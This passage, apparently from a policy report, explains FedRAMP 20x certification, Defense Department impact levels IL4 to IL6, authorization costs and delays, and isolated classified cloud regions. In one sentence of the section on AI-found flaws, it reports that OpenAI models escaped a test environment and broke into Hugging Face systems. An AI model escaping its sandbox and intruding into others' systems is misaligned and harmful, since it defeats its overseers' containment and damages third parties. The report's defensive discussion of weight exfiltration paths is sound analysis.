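Full certification became possible under the June 2026 rules. FedRAMP opened applications for Class A on August 3 and for Classes B and C on August 31. It announced the first full Class C certification on November 2, for the AI search company Perplexity. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, counted seven full Class A certifications at that point and none in Class B or D. Pilot certifications were held by 12 services in Class B and about 14 in Class C, and nearly 100 products had started the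 process. FedRAMP's Marketplace has labeled the pilot certifications separately since October 21, so buyers can tell which services have met the final rules.

Cloud services still cannot reach Class D through 20x. In June, FedRAMP planned a pilot for between October 2026 and March 2027, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* (2026). *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), by the consultancy Lazarus Alliance, reports that FedRAMP has since delayed the start to January 2027 and expects this phase to last until at least June. FedRAMP is due to publish a revised schedule by mid-December.

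That leaves little time before June 11, 2027, when FedRAMP stops taking new Rev5 applications. The Class D rules that come out of the pilot will go into the Consolidated Rules for 2027. If those rules are late, a new provider could temporarily have no route to Class D under either method. Providers that run their own data centers face more uncertainty, because in its September proposal FedRAMP was still planning how to develop 20x requirements for them.

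### Arguments for and against 20x

The strongest argument for 20x is that its evidence is recent. Rev5 has let providers go up to a year without updating their packages, while a 20x provider must update its package as the service changes. Participants in the second pilot were glad they no longer had to rush paperwork before an audit. FedRAMP also found that results collected over time gave users more confidence in a provider's security.

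FedRAMP also argues that fixed requirements discourage providers from doing better. If FedRAMP tells providers to do something every 30 days, almost none commit to doing it more often, even when their commercial service already does it daily. FedRAMP therefore removed most of its fixed values from Rev5 in 2026 and lets providers set their own.

A provider that chooses its own measures and writes its own checks can choose easy ones. Requiring four methods for each indicator helps little if all four miss the same mistake. Assessors are supposed to catch these problems, but those in the second pilot said they weren't sure how deeply or broadly to test, and FedRAMP concluded that they needed more guidance. Two assessors could therefore examine similar services quite differently and both approve them.

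The move also gives FedRAMP more work, because no sponsoring agency reads a 20x package first. FedRAMP's budget fell from $22 million to $11 million in fiscal 2025, according to Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). By May 2026 it was hiring again, and its *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) advertised for cloud security engineers. Software that reads JSON can save reviewers time, but they still have to judge whether a provider's checks prove anything.

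Most of the evidence that 20x works comes from FedRAMP, which designed it. The case for fresher evidence is still convincing for Classes A to C, because the alternative, a monthly scan and a year-old document, is weak. Nobody has yet tried the method on a live Class D certification.

### Flaws that AI finds

The new deadlines come as AI models are finding flaws faster than some companies can fix them. In July 2026, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded to companies that said they lacked the resources to deal with exploitable flaws within days. He said that companies unable to fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that his remarks followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging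 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Microsoft had already run into the problem. The AI developer Anthropic gave it and other software makers early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding bugs, so they could fix their products before attackers had similar tools. A ProPublica investigation, republished on *Renee Dudley's Techdirt Profile* (2026), describes internal documents and a recording of a mid-May Microsoft meeting. In April alone, the model found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. It found hundreds more in those two categories in products including Microsoft 365 and Teams, and most were still unpatched in mid-May.

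A manager told the engineers to treat May 31 as the day the rest of the world would catch up. The SharePoint team still expected to be busy for months. It planned to finish fixing the critical bugs first, start on the important ones in August, and then turn to about 300 "moderate" ones.

Microsoft's labels don't match FedRAMP's ratings, and the new FedRAMP limits weren't yet mandatory, so these figures don't show that Microsoft missed a deadline. A cloud provider can also block an attack on its own servers before repairing the code. Still, a plan measured in months is much longer than the limits of 12 hours or 2 days for the worst flaws in a Class D service.

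Fixing the most severe bugs first carries another risk. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, told ProPublica that an attacker can chain four low-level flaws into the equivalent of a severe one. Mythos can build such chains itself. FedRAMP's rules recommend that providers consider how a new flaw interacts with known ones, but a provider with hundreds of open bugs would have an enormous number of combinations to consider. Microsoft said it has long taken chaining into account and that it prioritizes bugs partly by how exploitable they are. It declined to say how many of the bugs it had fixed since the meeting.

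## What the Defense Department adds at IL4, IL5 and IL6

For anything above IL2, the lowest impact level, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) starts from a service's FedRAMP result, adds requirements and decides whether to grant a provisional authorization (PA). Most of the added requirements cover who may share the machines, how the cloud connects to military networks and who may work on it. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets out the requirements for providers. DISA has revised this guide since January 2025, and the changes to the staff requirements have the most practical effect.

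### From a FedRAMP result to a provisional authorization

To apply for IL4, IL5 or IL6, a provider needs a part of the Defense Department, such as the Army or a defense agency, to sponsor its service through a DISA website. If a civilian agency sponsored the service at FedRAMP, the provider needs a second sponsor.

An independent assessor tests the service against DISA's added requirements. DISA expects the same firm to do this and the FedRAMP assessment together, at the highest impact level the provider hopes to reach. Approval at that level automatically covers the lower ones. DISA's cloud assessment team then validates the assessor's report and writes an overall judgment of the risk. DISA's authorizing official signs the PA on behalf of the department's chief information officer.

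In January 2025 DISA still preferred services that came through the Joint Authorization Board, where the department's chief information officer had a seat. With the board gone, a new service has two routes. It can rely on an ATO from a civilian agency, which DISA tells reviewers to examine carefully because the agency may have accepted risks that the military should not. Or, if only one provider's service can meet a military need, the military organization that wants it can pay for a full assessment.

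DISA's review goes further than FedRAMP's check on the agency path, but it also relies largely on the assessor's report. Weak testing at the FedRAMP stage can therefore carry over into the PA.

Besides the listed controls, the reviewers consider where the data centers are, whether users can log in with military smart cards, and whether the service would keep working if the department cut itself off from the internet during a conflict. They also consider how closely the provider has tied the systems that administer the cloud to its corporate network. DISA gives no specifics on this, although an intruder who reached those systems could do far more damage than one who broke into a single customer's account.

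A PA applies to one service, not to the company that sells it. A software vendor that builds on an approved cloud inherits that cloud's compliance but still needs a PA for its own application. It may lose that PA if the underlying cloud loses its PA. Providers must give 30 days' notice of significant changes and six months' notice of a change of owner. DISA can revoke a PA, but it calls this an extreme measure and says it will first work with the provider on the problem.

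*239.7602-1 General*, a section of the department's procurement rules, generally allows a contracting officer to buy cloud services only from a provider that already holds a PA at the right level. The chief information officer can waive this requirement. A provider building a private cloud inside a US government facility can also win the contract before it has a PA, as long as it gets one before anyone uses the cloud for real work.

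### What the customer must do before it connects

DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) covers the customer's security requirements. A "mission owner" is the military program that uses the cloud. In the invented example, it is the Defense Relocation Office, which rented a chatbot to help service members move house.

The office would first write a business case, in which it would have to consider any cloud service that DISA itself offers, and then prepare its ATO. It would also have to register the chatbot's network ports and protocols, add the chatbot to the department's list of allowed traffic, and enter the cloud service in a database of connections. In that entry, it must name a certified cyber defense organization to watch over the system. A DISA office must separately approve the connection, which the PA does not cover.

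The office must also settle in the contract who owns the data, which country's law applies to it, and what the provider will do after an incident or if somebody puts classified data in the wrong place. DISA lists extra controls that customers can write into their contracts, 9 at IL4 and 13 each at IL5 and IL6. One requires the provider to quickly disable the accounts of people who pose a high risk. The customer must check these controls itself, and DISA acknowledges that it does not currently assess all of them before granting a PA.

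If the office rented bare machines instead of a finished chatbot, it would have to secure the operating systems as well. DISA publishes separate requirements for that work.

At every impact level, mission systems must be able to encrypt stored data with keys that only the customer controls. The customer can keep the keys in equipment on the military network, rent a dedicated key-storage device that it alone manages, or use a provider's key service that the National Security Agency (NSA) has evaluated. The evaluation takes at least three months. The NSA prefers to test the platform directly, but will accept the vendor's statements when it can't.

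Customer-held keys make it harder for a dishonest employee of the provider, or a hacker, to read what is on the disks. They also let the customer make its data unreadable without the provider's help, by destroying the keys. They don't protect data while a program is using it. DISA lets the customer's authorizing official accept the risk when an application can't work with customer-held keys, so a PA doesn't guarantee that a particular customer has this protection.

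### IL4

IL4 is for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and other non-public military data whose disclosure could do serious harm. This data can include information that directly supports military operations.

For IL4, DISA requires FedRAMP Moderate plus its own added controls, which it calls "FedRAMP+", and the applicable requirements of CNSSI 1253. CNSSI 1253 is the Committee on National Security Systems' standard for choosing controls, and the Defense Department applies it to its systems generally.

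IL4 doesn't require FedRAMP High, but a provider that has it can take a shorter route. DISA accepts the High result for IL4 after assessing some general readiness requirements and reviewing how the provider vets its staff. It says that the added controls "may be required" depending on the data, but elsewhere in the same guide it includes them in the High route without that qualification, so a provider may still have to meet them. Schellman lists DISA's acceptance of the High result among the main changes in the first edition to separate the rules for providers from those for customers.

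CNSSI 1253 rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, while FedRAMP applies the highest of the three ratings to the whole system. DISA writes the IL4 rating as "MMx", which means moderate confidentiality, moderate integrity, and an availability level that the customer sets in its contract. A military customer can therefore ask for strong confidentiality without also paying for high availability.

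The list of added controls is fairly short, and some only specify values for controls that FedRAMP already uses. For example, DISA requires an administrator's account to lock after three failed password attempts and stay locked until another administrator unlocks it. An ordinary user gets ten attempts if the system slows down repeated guesses. Other additions let the customer control encryption keys and keep data and services in places under US jurisdiction.

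**Separation.** An IL4 service may run in a public cloud on hardware shared with other customers. These are usually federal, state, local and tribal governments and the companies that support them, but DISA sometimes approves services with other commercial customers. The provider must show that software reliably keeps customers apart and that its monitoring would detect one customer trying to reach another's data. It must also be able to give police another customer's data without giving them military data.

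**Network.** Military users normally reach an IL4 cloud from NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network, over a private link. The link is often a fiber-optic cable between two routers in a commercial building where both networks have equipment. Traffic passes through a boundary cloud access point, a set of firewalls and intrusion detectors that DISA usually runs. The access point lets in replies to military users' requests and blocks traffic that starts in the cloud unless someone has specifically allowed it.

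The access point protects NIPRNet from the cloud, and DISA states that it does not protect the application in the cloud. The same cloud usually has its own internet connection for its other customers, and the provider only has to prove that nobody can use that connection as a back door into NIPRNet. Suppose Tidewater Archive, the invented company whose tester smuggled out dummy files through a public file-hosting site, had held an IL4 PA. The tester's upload would have left over the company's own internet connection without passing through the access point.

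**Staff and location.** Everyone at the provider who can reach the systems or the data must be a US citizen, a US national or a "US person", a legal category that includes permanent residents. In January 2025 DISA required at least a Tier 2 background investigation for IL4, on the government's scale from Tier 1 to Tier 5. The data must stay in the United States or its outlying areas, or on military premises under US jurisdiction, which can include bases abroad. An authorizing official can allow other locations.

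### IL5

IL5 is for CUI that its owner thinks needs more protection than IL4 gives, and for unclassified national security systems. A military customer can't put one of these systems at a lower level.

The Defense Department starts from FedRAMP High (now Class D) and adds DISA's controls and CNSSI 1253's requirements for high confidentiality and high integrity. National security systems must meet further controls.

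A PA granted before 2026 may have been based on less demanding requirements. In January 2025 DISA gave existing IL5 and IL6 services until the end of the year to meet the current requirements and told them to submit a plan for moving to the High baseline. Readers of an older IL5 assessment should check which baseline the assessor used.

**Separation.** The biggest change from IL4 to IL5 is who can share the hardware. Only clouds for the Defense Department or the federal government qualify for IL5. The provider must physically separate their infrastructure from everyone else's, including that of state and local governments, but can use software to separate federal customers from one another.

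The physical separation covers servers, storage and the network between them, but not the building, so IL5 servers can stand in the same hall as commercial ones. DISA also counts the systems that manage the cloud as part of the cloud's infrastructure, and requires a separate strong login system for IL5 administrators. But DISA's description of how typical IL4 and IL5 clouds connect allows management systems to link to the provider's corporate network, reach the internet and extend around the world. The requirement for physically separate servers is much clearer than any requirement for separate administration.

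A company may rent IL5 space to run a system for the government as a contractor, but not for its internal corporate work. An AI developer's private store of model weights would therefore not qualify, even if the developer sold the finished model to the military.

**Network.** IL5 uses the same private links and access points as IL4, but the service must also keep working fully for NIPRNet users if the department cuts NIPRNet off from the internet. At IL4, customers who want this must put it in the contract. The rule is meant to keep services running in wartime, and it doesn't require the provider to disconnect the cloud from the internet at other times.

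**Staff and location.** The citizenship and location rules are the same as at IL4. In January 2025 DISA required a Tier 2 investigation for staff without access to customer data and generally a more thorough Tier 4 investigation for staff with access. The one exception was for clouds that grant administrators special access only for a particular task and a limited time, where an administrator with a Tier 2 investigation could work on customer data under a supervisor with a Tier 4. The protection this gave depended on whether the supervisor could follow what the administrator was doing.

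### IL6

IL6 is for information classified up to Secret, and it differs from IL5 much more than IL5 differs from IL4. The provider has to build a separate cloud for it, which DISA expects to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial cloud. A flaw in the commercial software is therefore likely to be in the Secret copy too, although far fewer people could reach it there.

DISA's baseline for the Secret cloud starts with the FedRAMP High controls. Using these controls and FedRAMP's testing method does not give the cloud a FedRAMP certification. DISA then adds its own controls and CNSSI 1253's requirements for national security systems with high confidentiality and integrity.

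The last layer is CNSSI 1253's Classified Information Overlay, a set of amendments to a baseline that adds controls and changes values in existing ones. Where two values conflict, the overlay's applies. The customer is responsible for some of the added controls, so the provider doesn't have to meet them all. DISA's own list also has a few controls that appear only at IL6, such as requirements that people who maintain classified equipment hold clearances and be citizens.

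**Review.** For an IL6 cloud in a contractor's facility, DISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which clears companies and buildings for classified work, both validate the assessor's report. The building needs a facility clearance, which a provider can get only if a contract requires the provider to handle classified information. A company whose cloud isn't already in a cleared facility therefore can't get an IL6 PA before it wins a contract, but procurement rules normally require the PA before the contract is awarded. This favors providers that already do classified work.

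DISA also reserves the department's right to run penetration tests on the whole IL6 environment at any time. Such tests could provide evidence that doesn't come from an assessor the provider pays. But reserving the right doesn't commit the department to testing, so an outsider can't tell from a PA whether government testers have ever attacked a given cloud.

**Separation and network.** Only federal customers may use an IL6 cloud. As at IL5, software may separate these customers from one another, but the provider must physically separate the cloud from non-federal customers. At IL6, the cloud must also be a closed environment with its own computing, storage and management systems, in a facility approved for classified work.

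Users connect through SIPRNet, the department's Secret network, or another approved Secret network, and the provider's administrators must use SIPRNet credentials. Tidewater's tester would have found no public file-hosting site on such a network. But SIPRNet isn't completely physically isolated. Its traffic can travel over commercial carriers' lines, and DISA allows some users, such as traveling executives, to connect across the internet with approved encryption and gateways. Providers of isolated Secret regions may separate them more than this minimum requires.

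**Staff and location.** Only US citizens may have access. In January 2025 the minimum was a Tier 3 investigation and a Secret clearance, with Tier 5 for people whose mistakes or misconduct could affect the whole government. Each provider also needs at least five people with a Tier 5 investigation to attend higher-level meetings with the government. The clearance process also involves the company's senior management. The data must stay under US jurisdiction, as at the lower levels. A provider may not reuse its disks for less sensitive work.

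### Above Secret

DISA limits the impact levels to information classified Secret or below, so there is no level for Top Secret. Military programs with more sensitive data follow other department policies. DISA notes that the intelligence community offers approved clouds above Secret, and refers readers to the cloud team of the department's chief information officer for details.

The limit therefore reflects who is responsible for the information, not a judgment that commercial clouds are unsuitable for Top Secret work. Intelligence agencies approve their own systems under Intelligence Community Directive 503, a policy of the Director of National Intelligence. As elsewhere in the government, an authorizing official at each agency decides, and other agencies can reuse the evidence. DISA doesn't grant PAs for Top Secret clouds, so "IL7" has no official meaning.

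### Changes since January 2025

DISA issued a sixth release of the provider guide in December 2025, according to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*. It issued a seventh, which InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) describes, on June 30, 2026. "DoW" stands for Department of War, the name the department now uses in these documents.

The seventh release makes Tier 3 the basic background investigation for staff with system access at IL4, IL5 and IL6. This is a large change at IL4, where Tier 2 had been enough. DISA now also treats everyone at the provider with system access as an administrator. This can include developers, analysts, outside contractors and night on-call staff, though providers still have to work out what counts as "access" in their own clouds.

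A provider may escort a cleaner or repair worker who has no electronic access, but anyone who can log in, run commands or see protected information must meet the staff rules, even when escorted. This matters because Microsoft had relied on American escorts to carry out instructions from foreign engineers. The department has separately ordered a review of cloud providers' insider-threat programs, according to GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*.

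Providers can't carry out these investigations themselves. InfusionPoints, a consultancy that sells help with the new rules, argues that the department should phase in the requirement. The consultancy advises providers to record unvetted staff in their plans of action and to agree on temporary safeguards with the authorizing official. An IL4 or IL5 PA in late 2026 may therefore still cover a cloud where some staff have not had a Tier 3 investigation.

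FedRAMP's own changes may cause more trouble for reciprocity. DISA's January 2025 guide bases all three levels on lists of individual controls and an assessor's finding on each. A 20x package instead shows whether the service achieves broader security outcomes. A provider that reached Class C through 20x would have to give DISA more evidence, or DISA would have to decide which 20x results it can use in place of control findings. This becomes urgent for IL5 and IL6 in June 2027, when FedRAMP stops taking new Rev5 applications.

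### The three levels compared

| | IL4 | IL5 | IL6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | CUI and other non-public military data | More sensitive CUI; unclassified national security systems | Classified, up to Secret |
| Starting baseline | FedRAMP Moderate, or High as a shortcut | FedRAMP High | FedRAMP High |
| Added requirements | DISA's controls; CNSSI 1253 at moderate confidentiality and integrity | DISA's controls; CNSSI 1253 at high; more for national security systems | The same as for IL5 national security systems, plus the Classified Information Overlay |
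| Separation from non-federal customers | Logical | Physical, but the building may be shared | Physical, in a closed environment and an approved facility |
| Separation between federal customers | Logical | Logical | Logical |
| Military network | NIPRNet, through an access point | NIPRNet, through an access point; must work without the internet | SIPRNet or another approved Secret network |
| Who may have access | US citizens, nationals and US persons | US citizens, nationals and US persons | US citizens only |
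| Minimum investigation, January 2025 | Tier 2 | Tier 2, or generally Tier 4 with access to customer data | Tier 3 and a Secret clearance; Tier 5 for some |
| Basic investigation since June 2026 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 3, plus eligibility for classified access |
| Location | US jurisdiction | US jurisdiction | US jurisdiction, in a facility cleared for classified work |

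## How long authorization takes and what it costs

In 2025 FedRAMP cut its final review of a cloud service from more than a year to about a month. The earlier stages, from preparation to the sponsor's ATO, can still take a year or more. The most detailed official cost figures cover 2020 to 2022, when providers reported spending between $300,000 and $3.7 million.

### What each published time measures

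At the start of fiscal 2025, in October 2024, a new provider could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it could find a sponsor at all, according to FedRAMP (2025). FedRAMP's final review alone was taking more than a year, and sometimes nearly two.

By July 2025 FedRAMP put its typical review time at under five weeks, and by September at under 30 days. These figures cover FedRAMP's review, not the whole authorization process, and the five-week figure was for the queue of packages that agencies had already approved. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025), however, reports an estimate from the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, that "the time for authorizations" had fallen to about five weeks since the launch of 20x, the newer review method.

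If the expected two to three years included more than a year of final review, the other stages would still take roughly one to two years. This is only an estimate, and the actual time depends heavily on how much of its service a provider has to rebuild.

Suppose Tidewater Archive, the invented company that stores court files, spends eight months rebuilding its service and writing the package, five months looking for a sponsor, three months in testing and four months waiting for the agency's signature. FedRAMP's review then takes five weeks. The whole process takes about 21 months, but the review time FedRAMP accurately reports would cover only this last step.

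FedRAMP also quotes a 2023 complaint from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, about slow reviews of new products and changes to existing ones. Under the 2026 rules, providers give notice of major changes and no longer wait for approval, so the delay for changes should mostly disappear.

| Published time | What it measures | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 years | The whole process, for a provider that finds a sponsor | Start of fiscal 2025 |
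| 12 to 18 months | "New product review", which could mean one stage or several | December 2023 |
| 4 to 12 months | Approval of a significant change | December 2023 |
| Over 1 year, sometimes nearly 2 | FedRAMP's final review | Start of fiscal 2025 |
| Under 5 weeks | FedRAMP's final review | July 2025 |
| Under 30 days | FedRAMP's final review | September 2025 |

None of these figures covers the search for a sponsor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, asked agencies and providers what had caused them trouble for its report *Cloud Security* (2024). Providers said they had difficulty finding sponsors, and agencies said they lacked the money and staff to sponsor services. Agencies also complained of providers that submitted incomplete documents, and both groups complained of slow replies.

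### How many services get through

FedRAMP authorized 49 services in fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop. For fiscal 2025, GSA (2025) announced 114 by July, while FedRAMP counted 118 because it included four pilot approvals under 20x. By the end of September, FedRAMP had authorized 144 services, with 131 under the older method, Rev5, and 13 under 20x.

Much of the increase came from old applications. Nearly 90 services were waiting when fiscal 2025 began. Providers had submitted only 69 Rev5 packages that year by the end of July, so at least 45 of the 114 Rev5 approvals went to services that had applied earlier. FedRAMP can't repeat that part of the increase now that the backlog is gone. But demand was also rising, since the 69 packages already exceeded the previous full-year record of 67.

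The program has kept growing since. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* found 502 services on FedRAMP's Marketplace in the first half of 2026, and FedRAMP showed 557 on November 22, including 37 certified under 20x. These totals don't match the figure of about 660 for July 2026, which probably included services that the Marketplace total leaves out. Combining them to calculate an approval rate would be a mistake.

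The totals also cover every tier. By April 2023, the 24 largest civilian and military agencies had made 1,478 authorizations using FedRAMP, and GAO found that only 17% were for High services. A record year for FedRAMP as a whole could therefore include few new High services.

### What the reviews cost

GAO asked six civilian agencies what they spent on sponsoring services from 2020 through 2022. Five gave estimates, covering 59 services. Nearly all the estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000, but a few were as low as $12,000 and one was $706,000.

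| Sponsor | Services with estimates | Estimated cost per service |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | About $380,000 on average |
| Health and Human Services, department level | 16 | About $69,000 on average |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2 | $16,000 on average |
| Homeland Security | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 |
| Treasury | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 |
| Small Business Administration | 2 | About $18,000 on average |

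Two departments' averages account for 43 of the 59 services, so the figures show little about how costs vary between services. The agencies also counted different costs. Homeland Security and Treasury included the cost of authorizing their own systems that used the cloud service, and Homeland Security also included later annual assessments. Differences in accounting may partly explain why Veterans Affairs reported more than five times as much per service as Health and Human Services.

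GAO also questioned 13 providers, and eight reported costs. Their estimates totaled about $12.4 million, an average of roughly $1.5 million. All eight included the independent assessor's fees, but four left out their own labor and contractors. One provider's estimate of $367,000 covered only the assessor. A small business reported $3 million for the assessor, labor, contractors and infrastructure changes, which is probably closer to what a newcomer would spend.

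Even that may leave out the cost of maintaining a separate product. FedRAMP says its requirements had effectively forced providers to build government versions that cost more than their commercial ones. Nearly every service authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was such a version. GAO's cost ranges are not specific to High. They also don't cover IL5 or IL6 approvals, because GAO's sample of agencies did not include the Defense Department.

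Better figures are unlikely to be available soon. The 2022 FedRAMP Authorization Act requires FedRAMP to review the cost of assessments regularly, but FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* says that FedRAMP "has no insight" into these costs. In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed that providers report each assessment's cost, hours, and start and end dates. These reports would also have provided the first systematic data on how long assessments take.

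Companies objected that their assessment costs were confidential business information and varied too much to compare. Some commenters warned that companies might falsify their reports. FedRAMP withdrew the reporting proposal in February (*Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*, 2026). A week later, it also dropped a plan to collect and publish assessors' prices (FedRAMP, 2026).

### From a model's release to its approval

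The approval of AI models shows how these delays affect a fast-changing product. Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that gives customers access to models from several developers, is also available in GovCloud, AWS's cloud regions for government work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced approval for four models in GovCloud on May 23, 2025. A second announcement, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), followed on June 25, 2026.

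| Model | Public release | Approval announced | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | March 2024 | May 2025 | 14 months |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B (Meta) | April 2024 | May 2025 | 13 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version (Anthropic) | June 2024 | May 2025 | 11 months |
| GPT OSS (OpenAI) | August 2025 | June 2026 | Nearly 11 months, if AWS meant the first GPT OSS models |

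Developers replace models much faster than this. While the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet was awaiting approval, Anthropic released a revised version in October 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 came out on May 22, the day before AWS announced the approval of the first 3.5 Sonnet, so a government customer relying on that approval was three releases behind.

Some of the delay may have come from AWS rather than government reviewers, because AWS first had to decide to offer each model in GovCloud and then install and test it there. The announcements don't include dates for those steps. The High, IL4 and IL5 approvals were also announced together, so how much time the Defense Department's own review added is unknown.

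These lags are a poor guide to IL6 and Top Secret clouds, which the AWS announcements don't cover. A provider must first get the model into an isolated cloud and have cleared staff to run it. A provider that already operates such a cloud might add a model fairly quickly, but a newcomer could spend years building one and getting staff cleared. Intelligence agencies also make their own decisions about Top Secret systems, so an IL5 date is little help in predicting when they will approve the same model.

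Approval takes too long for a developer to rely on a separate review of each model when deciding where to keep weights. Weights need protection from the start of training, many months before any of the approvals in the table. A useful review would have to cover the storage system in advance and remain valid as new models arrived. The weights of Llama 3 and GPT OSS didn't need protection, since anyone can download them.

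### What shortens the wait

A provider that builds on a certified cloud inherits many of its safeguards and has less to document and test. AWS's models still took about a year, so inheritance doesn't guarantee a quick approval.

Priority status can save more time. FedRAMP restricted the second 20x pilot to a few groups, including AI services it had prioritized. It limited the first cohort to three services to meet a faster schedule, and approved them three and a half months after the pilot opened. That period doesn't include any preparation the providers had already done.

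Regular 20x applications have also moved quickly so far. FedRAMP certified Perplexity within nine weeks of opening applications for Class C. Will reports that more than 17 months passed between the announcement of 20x and its first Class A certification, but most of that time went into creating the program.

Some of the time saved comes from better packages. FedRAMP found that reviews in the second pilot went faster when providers used consistent file formats, explained what each piece of evidence was for and defined what would count as a failed check. Reviews also went faster when assessors had reviewed the code behind the automated checks. None of these practices makes the review less thorough, and some probably make it better.

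FedRAMP has done less for High applicants. In July 2026 FedRAMP (2026) announced two temporary Rev5 routes that don't require a sponsor, one for providers that have lost theirs and one for services that had passed an earlier readiness assessment. Both are limited to Classes B and C, so a Class D (formerly High) applicant whose sponsor drops out has to find another agency.

### Whether speed has cost scrutiny

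FedRAMP cleared its backlog partly by moving nearly all its staff onto the problem and partly by narrowing the review. According to FedRAMP, its board allowed reviewers to focus on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk themselves.

The program was also shrinking. MeriTalk's *Waterman Teases New FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service for 2026* reports that FedRAMP lost more than 50 employees during fiscal 2025 and had 28 that September, with a target of about 43 for the following year. Dudley and Burke found that by March 2026 it had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. People who had worked there told them it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that reforms had strengthened oversight, and that FedRAMP's job is to make sure agencies have enough information, "not to determine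 if a cloud service is secure enough".

A long review isn't necessarily a thorough one, however. When FedRAMP broke off its review of Microsoft's GCC High in October 2023, it had spent 480 hours on the service over more than three years, or about 12 weeks of work for one person. Many of the other services that waited over a year spent most of that time in a queue for review. Measuring the loss of scrutiny would require data on how many hours reviewers spent on each package before and after the change, and how often they sent packages back.

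The narrower review leaves more judgment to agencies, many of which can't do that work well. Dudley and Burke report that GAO had earlier found some agency reviews to be poor. FedRAMP responded around 2020 by reviewing new packages more closely. A High authorization from the next few years may therefore have had a stricter final review than one from 2025 or later, so the approval date matters when comparing two services.

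## How isolated Secret and Top Secret cloud regions work

A cloud provider groups its data centers into regions, each with its own copy of the provider's services. Regions for Secret and Top Secret data run much the same software as commercial regions, but they have no connection to the internet, and only people with security clearances operate them. Regions for unclassified government data have separate machines and accounts, but users can reach them over the internet.

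### Three degrees of isolation

In a shared commercial region, customers of all kinds rent space on the same machines, and software keeps them apart. Customers log in over the internet through a common identity system, which checks who each user is and what that user may do. The provider's engineers manage the region from the corporate network, often from several countries. An intruder could get in with a stolen password, through an employee's laptop, or through a flaw in the software that separates customers.

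A separate government region has its own machines, accounts and identity system. AWS describes its GovCloud regions as logically and physically isolated from its other regions and run only by US citizens. *Top Secret Azure Cloud for Feds* (Waters, 2021) reports that Microsoft's government clouds have their own data centers, fiber and US-citizen staff. However, some of those staff were escorts who carried out instructions from foreign engineers.

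"Physically isolated" here means that the equipment is separate, but data can still leave. AWS has published instructions for GovCloud customers who want newer AI models than GovCloud offers. Customers' programs can send prompts to a commercial region over the public internet, through an encrypted tunnel, or over private lines that meet in the customer's own network. AWS warns that the prompts then leave GovCloud. An intruder who controlled a GovCloud server with outgoing internet access could use the same kind of connection to steal files. At one gigabit per second, a two-terabyte model with a trillion weights would take about four and a half hours to upload.

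An air-gapped region has no internet connection. Users reach it through a classified network, such as SIPRNet for Secret or JWICS, the intelligence agencies' network, for Top Secret. According to Microsoft's *Announcing Azure Government Secret private preview and expansion of DoD IL5*, its Secret cloud is limited to agencies and partners who already have authorized access to a connected classified network. Providers also call a region air-gapped if it receives files over a one-way link, so the term doesn't always mean that the region has no connection to a less trusted network.

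| | Shared commercial region | Separate government region | Air-gapped region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Anyone | Governments and their contractors | Agencies and contractors with access to a classified network |
| Identity system | Common to commercial customers | Separate | Separate, inside the classified environment |
| Remaining paths to the outside | Internet, provider's corporate network, other customers on the same machines | Internet, private lines, provider's management systems | Classified networks, transfer systems, removable media, staff, deliveries |

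### Buildings, staff and keys

AWS (2025) says the data centers of AWS Secret-West, which opened in October 2025, follow Intelligence Community Directives in their design, construction and operation. The most sensitive intelligence work must take place in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which has controlled doors, alarms and protection against eavesdropping. People normally leave their phones outside.

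The staff inside have to replace broken machines, install software and answer customers' questions without letting the company's other engineers log in. Finding enough people with security clearances is hard, and if the team is small, one administrator may have access that a larger team would divide among several people.

The region also needs its own signing keys for logins. When a user logs in, the identity system issues a token, a short digital statement of who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. Other services accept the token if the signature is valid, so anyone with the key can impersonate any user whose tokens it signs. If the isolated region generates its own keys internally and trusts no others, a thief who steals the commercial cloud's signing key can't use it to impersonate users there.

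The vendor writes and signs software updates outside the region, and the region has to accept them in some form. An attacker who controlled the vendor's development systems could get a malicious update signed and wait for cleared staff to install it. Testers inside the region may catch it, but they can't easily inspect millions of lines of code.

### Moving files across the boundary

Files enter through a cross-domain solution, a system that controls how information moves between networks with different security rules. An NSA office sets the requirements for these systems under a program called Raise the Bar and oversees their testing, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*.

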